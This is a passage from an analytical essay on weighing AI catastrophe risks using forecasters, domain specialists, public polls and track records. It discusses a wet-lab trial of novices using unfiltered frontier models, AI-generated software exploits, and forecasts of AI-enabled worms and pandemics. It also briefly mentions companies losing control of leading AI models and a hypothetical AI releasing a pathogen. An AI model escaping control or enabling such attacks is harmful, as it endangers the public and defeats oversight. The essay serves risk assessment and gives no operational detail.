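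Half of the participants, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI. The other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped to fund the trial, so it is reassuring that the people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

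Five of the 76 people without AI completed all three core tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with AI (5.2%). The difference is not statistically significant, but with nine successes in total the trial couldn't measure AI's effect precisely. The 95% range for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

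The results for partial progress were somewhat different. In growing cells, 69% of AI users succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked, more AI users than non-users reached the step. After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues added an analysis that pooled all five tasks. They estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

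These results apply to beginners using models from mid-2025. Those models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the assembly task, and later models may make fewer such errors. Skilled users could also get more out of the same model, since they can recognise wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. Nobody in the trial had more than two weeks' practical experience with the main techniques, so the trial provides no evidence about how much AI helps trained biologists.

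The trial was also easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project. But a real attacker could spend longer than eight weeks on the work or recruit someone who already knew how to do it.

Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while participants with AI became less convinced that it had. This is a good reason to be cautious about any panel's guesses about how useful AI is for a job its members haven't tried to do with it.

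### Predicting the trial

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, report the median forecasts of how many novices would complete the core tasks:

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
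|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Virologists were the least accurate about both groups, although there were only 17 of them, so the difference could be due to chance. Their main mistake was to overestimate beginners in general. They may have done these tasks hundreds of times and forgotten how hard they once were. They expected AI to raise the success rate by a factor of only about 1.3, while the superforecasters expected it to double. The virologists' estimate was closer to both the actual result and the pooled estimate of 1.4.

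The trial's designers made a similar mistake. After consulting experts and running pilots, they planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They also misjudged which tasks would stop people. They expected growing cells to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. DNA assembly and virus production proved much harder than expected. This error is more worrying than a wrong percentage because specialists are mainly supposed to identify the limiting step.

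An analyst also cannot correct such panels' estimates by always adjusting them in the same direction. Forecasters underestimated how soon AI would match virologists on a test, then overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

The same survey asked about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, the same as in the earlier study. The experts in that study had said their estimate would rise to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists, which o3 had done months before the new survey. The two panels had different members, and some respondents may not have heard about o3. People may also be bad at predicting how they will react to evidence, so it's worth repeating a conditional question once the condition has been met.

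After learning the trial's results, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the estimates became more alike, though the forecasters had seen one another's forecasts by then.

Forecasters also estimated what they would consider the outbreak risk to be if someone repeated the trial with newer models. The median was 0.3% if 5% of AI users completed the core tasks, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. These answers lie close to a straight line that starts at 0.2% and rises by 0.02 percentage points for each percentage point of success. At a success rate of 5%, about two-thirds of the risk therefore doesn't depend on the novices' success. It presumably comes from skilled people, governments and laboratory accidents, since the question covered both accidental and deliberate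 releases.

This would explain why such a surprising result changed the risk forecasts so little. It also suggests that the next experiment should recruit people with some training. If the experiment were repeated with novices, the median forecast was that AI users would have a success rate of 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Those figures could easily be too low, given how badly forecasters underestimated AI on the virology test.

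### Computer worms

Published forecasts from cybersecurity specialists are scarcer. For *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), Halstead and Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to survey eight cybersecurity experts and 13 superforecasters in the summer of 2025. Only four of the experts answered a second round that winter. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

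A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. The survey concerned worms that destroy or encrypt data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did in 2017. Both used hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency and leaked less than three months earlier. Halstead and Righetti conclude that the hardest step is developing an "elite exploit", a way to take control of widely used software without the victim clicking on anything. The experts and superforecasters broadly agreed.

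Suppose a freely downloadable AI model with no safeguards enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such an exploit within three months. In that scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 at 41%, and the median superforecaster put it at 15%. The two groups agreed much more closely on how much AI would multiply the risk than on the level of risk. The experts' figure was 3.5 times their estimate without further AI progress, and the superforecasters' was three times theirs.

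Those multipliers imply starting estimates of about 12% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. Halstead and Righetti count NotPetya as the only data-destroying worm between 2009 and 2025 that did about $10 billion in damage, a rate of 6% a year. That is closer to the superforecasters' estimate, but it hardly rules out the experts'. If the true rate were 12% a year, there would still be a roughly 40% chance of no more than one such attack in 17 years.

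Past attacks are more useful for checking another of the survey's results. The median expert expected worms to cause $15 billion in damage in 2026 if AI made no further progress, and the median superforecaster expected $10 billion. The historical average is around $1 billion a year, and Halstead and Righetti reject both estimates as implausible.

As in biology, the panel's AI forecasts were too late. The median expert expected AI to provide this help with exploits in 2031 or 2032 (the report gives both dates), and the median superforecaster expected it two years earlier. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which produced 181 working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser. An earlier Claude model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Halstead and Righetti can't rule out that a version of Mythos without safeguards would already meet the survey's condition.

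Halstead and Righetti also estimated the risk by multiplying estimates of whether an attacker is able to release a worm, whether they are willing to, and how much damage it would do. The panel supplied the first two estimates, and Halstead and Righetti supplied the third because it depends more on economics than on hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides risk further. Its nine models separate the number of attackers from how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much harm results. It draws on a Delphi study, in which experts answer in several rounds and see one another's reasoning.

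The worm survey could have divided the question further among panels, because skill at hacking doesn't help much in predicting whether a government would want to release a worm. Governments' willingness was one of the points respondents disagreed on most.

Panels may also mean different harms by cyber risk. The 111 national security practitioners surveyed by the Institute for Security and Technology ranked AI's ability to find and exploit software flaws as the biggest cyber risk by a wide margin, according to Cybersecurity Dive. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's broader panel about losses from cybercrime, many respondents emphasised deception, such as deepfakes and personalised scam messages. The median expert on that panel expected losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress was slow and $70 billion if rapid. A benchmark needs separate entries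 for software exploitation and fraud because research that makes software harder to break into would do little to prevent fraud.

### Whether specialists exaggerate their own hazard

If people join a field because they worry about its subject, biosecurity and nuclear specialists should overestimate the risks they study, just as AI safety researchers might. The 2022 tournament is a small test of this. Its biological forecasts are in Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, and its nuclear forecasts are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*. A larger test is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), for which Williams, Karger and colleagues surveyed 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters. In the table, a catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity.

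| Event | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 8% | 4% | 2.1 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons by 2100 | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7.5 |
| Catastrophe from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 3% | 0.8% | 3.8 |
| Extinction from engineered pathogens by 2100 | 1% | 0.01% | 101 |
| Catastrophe from natural pathogens by 2100 | 0.85% | 1% | 0.8 |
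| Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people by 2045 | 5% | 1% | 5.2 |

Specialists gave the higher estimate in every row except natural pathogens. Most of the gaps are no larger than those for AI, where the ratios were 6.3 for catastrophe and 8.1 for extinction. The ratio of 101 is based on estimates from seven biological experts, and the organisers recruited some of the tournament's experts for their interest in existential risk. The 2024 survey is better evidence because it had far more specialists.

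However, the tournament's nuclear questions allow a comparison with outsiders other than superforecasters. Experts from other fields also put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 8%, and a separate sample of college graduates put it at 10%, so the superforecasters were the unusual group on this question. Nuclear specialists gave nearly three times the odds of extinction that experts from other fields did, but generalists who study existential risk gave slightly higher odds than the specialists. A specialist panel can therefore differ a lot from superforecasters without exaggerating its own hazard more than other experts do.

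The superforecasters' nuclear estimates are also hard to reconcile with one another. In 2022, their median estimate was 1.83% for a nuclear catastrophe that would kill about 800 million people by 2050. In 2024, another group of superforecasters gave 1% for one that would kill at least 10 million by 2045. Even with the earlier deadline and changes in the world since 2022, the smaller disaster should still be much more likely than the larger one.

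The biological experts were inconsistent in a different way. Their estimate of the chance that an engineered pathogen would kill over 1% of humanity was more than twice the superforecasters' estimate. Yet their median forecast was for zero bioweapon attacks killing at least 100,000 people by 2050, and they expected slightly fewer deadly laboratory escapes than superforecasters did. Williams suggests that they may not have connected their overall estimates to particular causes, or may have had in mind a cause the questions left out, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen. If they were thinking of AI, their high estimates would depend partly on a judgment outside their expertise.

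These differences could greatly change a benchmark. Suppose a funder combined the answers of the tournament's specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, using each specialist's answer about their own hazard. Pathogens would make up 22% of the extinction benchmark, compared with 2% using superforecasters' answers. Their share of the catastrophe benchmark would hardly change, at 13% instead of 12%.

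Using hazard specialists instead of AI safety researchers replaces one possible selection effect with another, and this is riskiest when the specialists estimate the chance of extinction. Specialists and superforecasters agreed much more closely on how much a given AI capability would multiply a nearer, smaller risk. The multiplier was about five for an epidemic and three for a computer worm. An analyst could take those multipliers from specialists, use tests of current models to determine their capabilities, and have the hazards ranked by a panel whose members don't specialize in any of them.

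Shared framings could still affect the result, because the same few people and organisations produced much of this evidence. Righetti helped write both the worm report and the novice trial, and the Forecasting Research Institute collected forecasts for both.

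## Using policymakers and the public

A benchmark requires both estimates of how likely each harm is and judgments about how much each harm matters and how much risk is acceptable. Forecasting skill and technical knowledge don't help much with those judgments. The public and its elected representatives have a stronger claim than experts to make them, though they are poorly suited to estimating probabilities.

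### Who should weigh the harms

Value weights can change a ranking even when everyone accepts the same probabilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters thought nuclear weapons more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI more likely to cause extinction. Suppose a funder accepts their medians and treats extinction as K times as bad as a catastrophe that humanity survives. Subtracting the chance of extinction from the chance of catastrophe leaves 1.75% for AI and 3.93% for nuclear weapons. The scores are then 1.75 + 0.38K for AI and 3.93 + 0.074K for nuclear weapons, so AI ranks first if K is above about 7. (Subtracting medians is only approximate.)

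Someone who counts only the people killed would set K at 10 or less, because extinction kills at most ten times as many people as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Someone who also counts the generations who would never be born might set it in the millions. A good record of forecasting elections or gold prices doesn't qualify anyone to choose between these two views.

No future event will show whose value of K was correct, so the usual reason for deferring to experts, that they are right more often, doesn't apply. The people who would suffer the harm, and pay to prevent it, therefore have a good claim to decide. AI safety researchers represent them poorly, since many entered the field through a movement that gives unusual weight to the distant future. Legislators also have to compare AI with everything else a government could spend money on, and voters can remove them.

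This claim has limits. Future generations can't answer a poll, and a poll in one country leaves out foreigners who face the same danger. A private donor may also be entitled to follow their own values, while a government research agency has a stronger duty to follow the public's.

A more practical objection is that people rarely report values and probabilities separately. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes an Associated Press and NORC poll in which about eight in ten US adults called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, and slightly fewer than half said it of competing with China. Like the machine-learning authors' ratings of concern, these answers combine judgments of likelihood and severity, and perhaps also of whether the government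 can prevent the harm.

If a funder treats such ratings as pure value weights and multiplies them by experts' probabilities, likelihood may count twice. Suppose two harms are equally bad, but one is twice as likely and the public rates it twice as important for that reason. Multiplying the ratings by the experts' probabilities gives the more likely harm four times the score of the other, and a benchmark share of 80% instead of 67%.

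A questionnaire could reduce the problem by fixing the probabilities, for example by asking people to choose between two programmes that would each eliminate a one-in-a-thousand chance of a different harm. Some respondents would ignore the stated odds and answer from their own beliefs. Asking them separately how likely they think each harm is would help detect this. *Priorities for Preventive Action* (2014), a study of Americans' reactions to 100 public risks, measured how deadly people thought each risk was and compared their answers with actual deaths and media coverage. For most AI catastrophes, there are no death counts to compare with.

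### The polls of September 2026

The research firm Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six countries for Politico between 13 and 15 September 2026. According to the Ukrainian-language outlet Irtafax (2026), between 55% and 65% in each country saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while 22% to 33% saw a very low risk or none. An average of 12% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the United States, 17% said this, another 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate, according to Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026).

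Between 45% and 51% of respondents in each country favoured a pause in developing more powerful AI, while 31% to 40% wanted development to continue. The pause option included the view that AI is already good enough, and the option to continue mentioned significant benefits. The Romanian outlet Digi24 reports that 53% of respondents in Canada and Britain would let their country fall behind in AI for the sake of safety.

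The stated margin of error is 2.2 percentage points, but the wording of the question probably matters more. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for restrictions on advanced AI, reported that just under two-thirds of US adults supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. Politico's US figure was 48%, even though its poll came almost a year later, during a public alarm about AI. In the institute's poll, nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development, so at least a third must have supported both positions. Quoting only one of the two answers would misrepresent these people's views.

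CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a poll of 2,051 US adults from the same week. Respondents generally wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who chose a pause in Politico's poll might have preferred a slowdown.

Unlike questions about a pause, the CBS poll also helps with dividing money among risks. Most respondents worried that AI would harm people on its own, but more of them worried that people would use AI to do harm. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found the same order later that month. In that poll, 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about misuse. If these answers reflected only values, they would support moving some effort from loss of control to misuse, but they probably also reflect a belief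 that misuse is more likely.

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a US think tank, told Politico that the results fit a classic technology panic, with few harms today and much fear of the future. In every country surveyed except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI. That inexperience is a fair reason not to use their answers as probability estimates, but a weaker reason to discount the public's value weights, because people can say how bad a pandemic would be without having used a chatbot.

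### How the public can look both more and less worried than experts

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked members of the public its 2026 question about an AI-caused event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. Their median probability for such an event by 2050 was 35%, well below the medians for experts and superforecasters. Yet O'Donovan and colleagues found that the British public was three times as likely as AI researchers to think that AI's risks outweigh its benefits.

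These results are compatible. Experts know more about the infrastructure failures and cyberattacks that could cause the smaller event, and someone who mainly pictures killer robots could easily overlook these causes. Whether AI is good or bad overall is a broader question, and a person's answer also depends on how much they expect to gain from the technology.

"Moderate risk" also has no fixed numerical meaning. Among the machine-learning authors surveyed in 2023, 58% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. If members of the public call anything above 5% "moderate", Politico's 55% to 65% is close to that 58%. One person could, without contradiction, give the smaller event a 35% chance by 2050, give extinction a 5% chance at some later time, and call the extinction risk moderate.

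The public looks much less worried about AI when surveys ask people to rank risks. YouGov's *English speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* reports that when people chose the three likeliest causes of human extinction from a list, only 9% to 16% in each country included AI, while 53% to 65% included nuclear war. But someone could consider AI a serious danger and still think three other causes were more likely.

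The number of choices respondents get also matters. In June 2026, Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and just over a third ranked AI among their top concerns for the next five years, according to GZERO Media (2026). At about the same time, a poll of 3,008 registered US voters asked for their top two issues, and 6% named AI. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of the same voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

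Twenty-five percent of the voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues, while about 2% thought it likely and did rank AI that high. So only about 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a top issue, hardly more than the 6% of all voters. Some may not have meant "likely" literally, some may expect extinction to be far off, and some may think that nothing can be done. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted by the Los Angeles Times, said he had no way to control how AI develops and was most concerned about jobs, including his own. A low ranking could therefore reflect doubt that the risk can be reduced, and a funder shouldn't take it to mean that voters place little value on reducing it.

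### Percentages and odds

Asking the public for numbers creates other problems. The tournament's organisers surveyed 912 college graduates through Prolific, a website that recruits paid survey participants. The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten events with known probabilities, such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then asked them to answer by filling in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

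| Median estimate by 2100 | As a percentage | As 1 in X, after the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimates fell by factors of 750,000 and 600,000. The follow-up changed both the answer format and the information people saw, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from asking for odds. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, one of the organisers, describes a further survey that left out the least likely examples. Several people in that survey chose the lowest number on offer. Karger says they may have badly misjudged the probability or may have been trying to say that the risk was very low.

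The public's answer to another question suggests that most people didn't believe the smaller figures. When the organisers asked in which year humanity would go extinct, the median answer was 2500. If the chance of extinction stayed at 1 in 15 million for every 77 years or so, it would take about 800 million years for extinction to become as likely as not. At 5%, it would take about a thousand years, which is much closer to the public's answer. The risk could change over time, but if someone expected it to grow gradually, no plausible increase would reconcile 1 in 15 million by 2100 with extinction in 2500.

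The experiment is less damaging than it first appears for deciding how to divide effort. The median estimate for AI was 40% of the median for extinction from all causes in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up, so AI's relative importance changed little even though the absolute estimate fell almost to zero. But this could be a coincidence, because if people choose the lowest available number for every danger, each will get the same share of the all-causes median, whatever people think of it.

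Karger said the institute had not yet tried the same experiment on experts or superforecasters. They should be less sensitive to it, since many had already settled on a figure and superforecasters regularly work with probabilities. But even a much smaller effect would matter, since a hundredfold reduction would take the tournament AI experts' estimate of extinction from 3% to 0.03%. There is also less reason to expect the public's estimates to be accurate, because the tournament's forecasters did better on short-range questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

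### Surveys of policymakers

Very little evidence exists on how policymakers rank AI risks. No one appears to have published a survey in which a representative sample of legislators or civil servants ranked these risks or gave comparable probabilities for each.

The nearest substitute is the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of national security professionals, who ranked software exploitation first among cyber risks. Mauro (2026), in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, calls it the first survey of its kind. The survey sought people with significant experience in fields such as intelligence, military planning, diplomacy and AI policy. Many respondents were not serving officials, so the combined results don't represent policymakers.

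The results are also already dated. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, lead researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that the survey closed before the recent incidents in which companies lost control of leading AI models, and that these would surely have influenced the answers. Many respondents had already revised their predictions in the preceding months.

An individual official's risk estimate can also be hard to interpret. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about AI and then put the chance of human extinction at about 15%, five times the median estimate of the tournament's AI experts. A survey of legislators would be more useful if it asked them to choose between programmes that prevent different harms, because such trade-offs are part of their job.

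### When the field's warnings reach its judges

A representative sample of the public avoids the selection effect of career choice but not community influence, because people who have never met an AI safety researcher can still get their estimates from one through the news.

In September 2026, AI researchers' own risk estimates were reaching the public on a large scale. An Anthropic researcher had publicly resigned over the danger of extinction, and another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, had put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Soon afterwards, a campaigner outside the European Parliament cited an Anthropic employee's estimate of more than 10% and compared AI to an aeroplane with a one-in-ten chance of exploding. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 69% of the 1,277 US adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the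 news that major AI companies wanted a slowdown. In all six countries in Politico's poll, people tended to think that AI laboratory staff sincerely believed their own warnings.

Policymakers hear the warnings more directly. The campaign group ControlAI explains its method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. Its staff show lawmakers a 2023 statement that calls reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, then go through the famous scientists and company heads who signed it. The Future of Life Institute likewise supported and partnered in the survey of national security professionals. The institute may have influenced the choice of loss of control as a main subject, though this doesn't mean that it influenced the professionals' answers.

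Some of this influence is deliberate. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that advocates should engage the public on AI risk because governments respond to public demand, especially on issues voters consider important. Trying to persuade voters is a normal part of democracy, but if advocates succeed and a funder then cites public concern as independent support for the field's estimates, the funder is counting the same opinion twice. Polling more people would not make that support independent, for the same reason Goldman gives about followers who repeat a guru's belief.

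The public has also heard President Trump call the warnings a hoax and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, play down the danger. Among people who voted for Trump in 2024, 44% favoured a pause and 40% favoured continuing. They were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to call the laboratory staff's warnings a marketing ploy.

The share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, which gives a rough idea of how much the September news changed opinion. With samples of about 1,300, a three-point change could be due to chance. But the question was about AI's present effects, so beliefs about extinction may have moved much more.

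Safety researchers' influence on the public is a smaller problem when people are asked how bad different harms would be than when they are asked how likely those harms are. A voter who takes a 10% risk estimate from a safety researcher can still decide independently how extinction compares with mass unemployment. But a campaign that discusses only extinction may affect which harms the voter thinks to compare. Pollsters could test this by randomly giving some respondents a warning about misaligned AI and others an equally vivid one about engineered pandemics, then asking everyone to divide a research budget between the two. If the division depended strongly on which warning people had just read, a funder would have little reason to treat it as the public's settled view.

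## Checking each panel against events that have resolved

Track records are the most direct way to avoid relying on the field's own risk estimates. Once a forecasting question has resolved, meaning its outcome is known, an analyst can score everyone who answered it, whatever their profession or their reasons for joining it. Whether an AI system won a medal in a particular year doesn't depend on AI researchers' warnings, even though those warnings can change what voters and other forecasters believe.

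Nobody can wait for a question about extinction to resolve, so an analyst has to judge people's answers to it by how well those people did on other questions.

### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here are two invented forecasters:

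| Did the event happen? | Forecaster A | A's score | Forecaster B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 0.09 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Yes | 60% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.01 |
| No | 30% | 0.09 | 10% | 0.01 |
| No | 40% | 0.16 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Average | | 0.125 | | 0.208 |

B was closer on three of the four questions but has the worse average, because B was 90% sure of something that didn't happen. Forecasters also get their best expected score by giving the probability they actually believe. Someone who thinks the probability is q can expect a score of q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f² for answering f, which is lowest when f = q.

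The comparison is fair only if the panels answer the same questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average score of p(1 − p) (lower is better) does better to skip any question whose true probability lies between p and 1 − p, even if they know that probability exactly. For example, someone averaging 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8) would do better to skip coin tosses, which have an expected score of 0.25.

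Forecasts of rare events are harder to check. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts gave extinction from AI a 3% chance and superforecasters gave it 0.38%. If an event with those two forecasts doesn't happen, the scores are 0.0009 and 0.00001, which are almost the same. The evidence would favour the lower forecasts by 20 to 1 only after about 110 independent events of this kind had failed to happen. If a single such event did happen, it would favour the higher forecasts by about 8 to 1, but nobody could score the forecasts if that event were extinction.

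### The tournament three years later

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions (counting sub-questions) had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

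Individual superforecasters and experts did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other predicting that current trends would continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, so expecting little change was enough to score well.

Accuracy on these questions didn't correlate with long-term risk estimates, but forecasting skill could still be related to those estimates. If only 30% of the variation in these scores reflected lasting skill, a true correlation of 0.3 would show up as about 0.16 (0.3 × √0.3), which could easily go undetected with 169 participants.

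Both groups expected much less AI progress than occurred. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. The Brier scores in the last row treat each outcome as a yes-or-no question.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
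| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average Brier score | 0.82 | 0.58 |

Both groups would have done better by answering 50% every time. The experts were less wrong, but the four outcomes aren't independent, since faster progress in language models would raise all four scores. Counted as a single surprise, the outcomes favour the experts' view of AI progress by perhaps 2.5 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

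On climate technology, though, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Both groups also overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air, the experts by more. In both fields, the experts had expected faster technological change than the superforecasters did. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, a difference that doesn't show in the overall scores.

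These scores don't show how well AI safety researchers forecast, because the tournament didn't separate them from other AI experts. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Bostrom wrote a book that drew many people into AI safety, so deciding which group was closer will still depend on the judgment of someone influential in the field.

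Forecasters have sometimes done better on AI since then. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts for the end of 2025 were about right on tests of AI research and advanced mathematics, but 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents had apparently not extrapolated the existing trend. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that in the summer of 2026, top forecasters, both human and AI, still gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of mathematics' Millennium Problems that year, which it then did.

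### What errors about speed imply about danger

Someone can be badly wrong about how fast AI will improve and still be right about how dangerous it is. Ignoring catastrophes from weaker systems, the chance of an AI catastrophe by some date is

P(catastrophe) = P(advanced AI) × P(catastrophe, given advanced AI).

Benchmark results bear mainly on the first factor. In the 2023 debate between concerned and sceptical forecasters, the median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100, and a 0.12% chance of existential catastrophe. If the 90% rose to 100% with the second factor unchanged, the chance of catastrophe would rise only to about 0.13%. Almost all of the median sceptic's disagreement with the concerned group is about the second factor.

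Faster progress can also affect the second factor because it leaves less time to prepare. LEAP's experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress to 2030 was slow and at 10% if it was rapid. Someone who accepts those answers should raise their estimate of the risk if progress turns out to be rapid, but by a factor of five at most.

The errors might also come from good forecasters' usual method, which is to start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly for the present case. Astral Codex Ten raises the possibility that this method works unusually badly for AI, where people who extrapolate from one big idea, such as steady gains from larger models, have done better. If superforecasters' low estimates of the risk of catastrophe come from the same method, their errors about AI progress are a reason to trust those estimates less. But some experts see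 the errors as correlated, amounting to a single failure that may not recur.

People who correctly predicted the speed of AI progress may still be poor judges of its consequences. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. He correctly predicted chatbots, then AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run in 2024. He also predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided along ideological lines, but neither happened as described. A later scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but they still compete. Whether advanced AI leads to catastrophe depends partly on governments and companies, and Nardo thinks forecasters' record on politics is much worse than their record on AI progress.

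### Rewarding people for predicting each other

Reciprocal scoring, which the tournament used for distant years, rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that if every team expects the other teams to aim for accuracy, the best way to match them is to be accurate too.

In *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021), Karger, Monrad and colleagues tested the method on questions whose answers could be checked. They randomly assigned some participants to predict the forecasts of a separate group of superforecasters and others to predict the events themselves. The two sets of participants were about equally accurate, and both did better than people who simply gave their opinions. According to *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review of such methods, people scored on other forecasters' answers also spent as much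 time and consulted as many sources as those scored on events. In a second study, two teams of experienced forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how COVID-19 policies would affect deaths.

The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring can make people work as hard as ordinary scoring does. The superforecasters' answers were a good target because superforecasters are accurate on short-range questions. No panel has shown that its answers about extinction are a good target, so using the method there would be circular again, because it would score forecasts against shared opinion. Having each camp predict the other's answers wouldn't solve this, because it would test only how well each camp knows the other.

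LEAP's first report, published in late 2025, presented a forecast of other people's views as a direct forecast of AI progress. The survey had asked experts what percentage of LEAP's panelists would, in December 2030, choose each of three scenarios as the closest match to reality. On average, the experts expected 23% to choose the "rapid" scenario, in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and completes years of research in days or weeks. The report described the 23% as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. The institute corrected the error after readers pointed it out.

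The difference is like that between a candidate's share of the vote and their chance of winning. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid", and another sees a 23% chance that all of them will and otherwise expects none to. Both should answer 23%, though the first thinks "rapid" has no chance of a majority and the second gives it a 23% chance. An analyst who multiplied this 23% by the 10% risk of catastrophe under rapid progress would be treating a vote share as a probability. Since the panelists themselves will supply the answer in 2030, the result won't be an independent check on them.

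### Near-term questions that split the camps

A funder can learn more from questions on which two camps strongly disagree and which will resolve within a few years. Suppose the worried camp gives some event a 40% chance, the sceptical camp gives it 5%, and the funder initially trusts both equally. If the event happens, the odds become 8 to 1 in favour of the worried camp, and the funder should give that camp's view 89% of the weight. If it doesn't happen, the worried camp's weight falls from 50% to about 39%.

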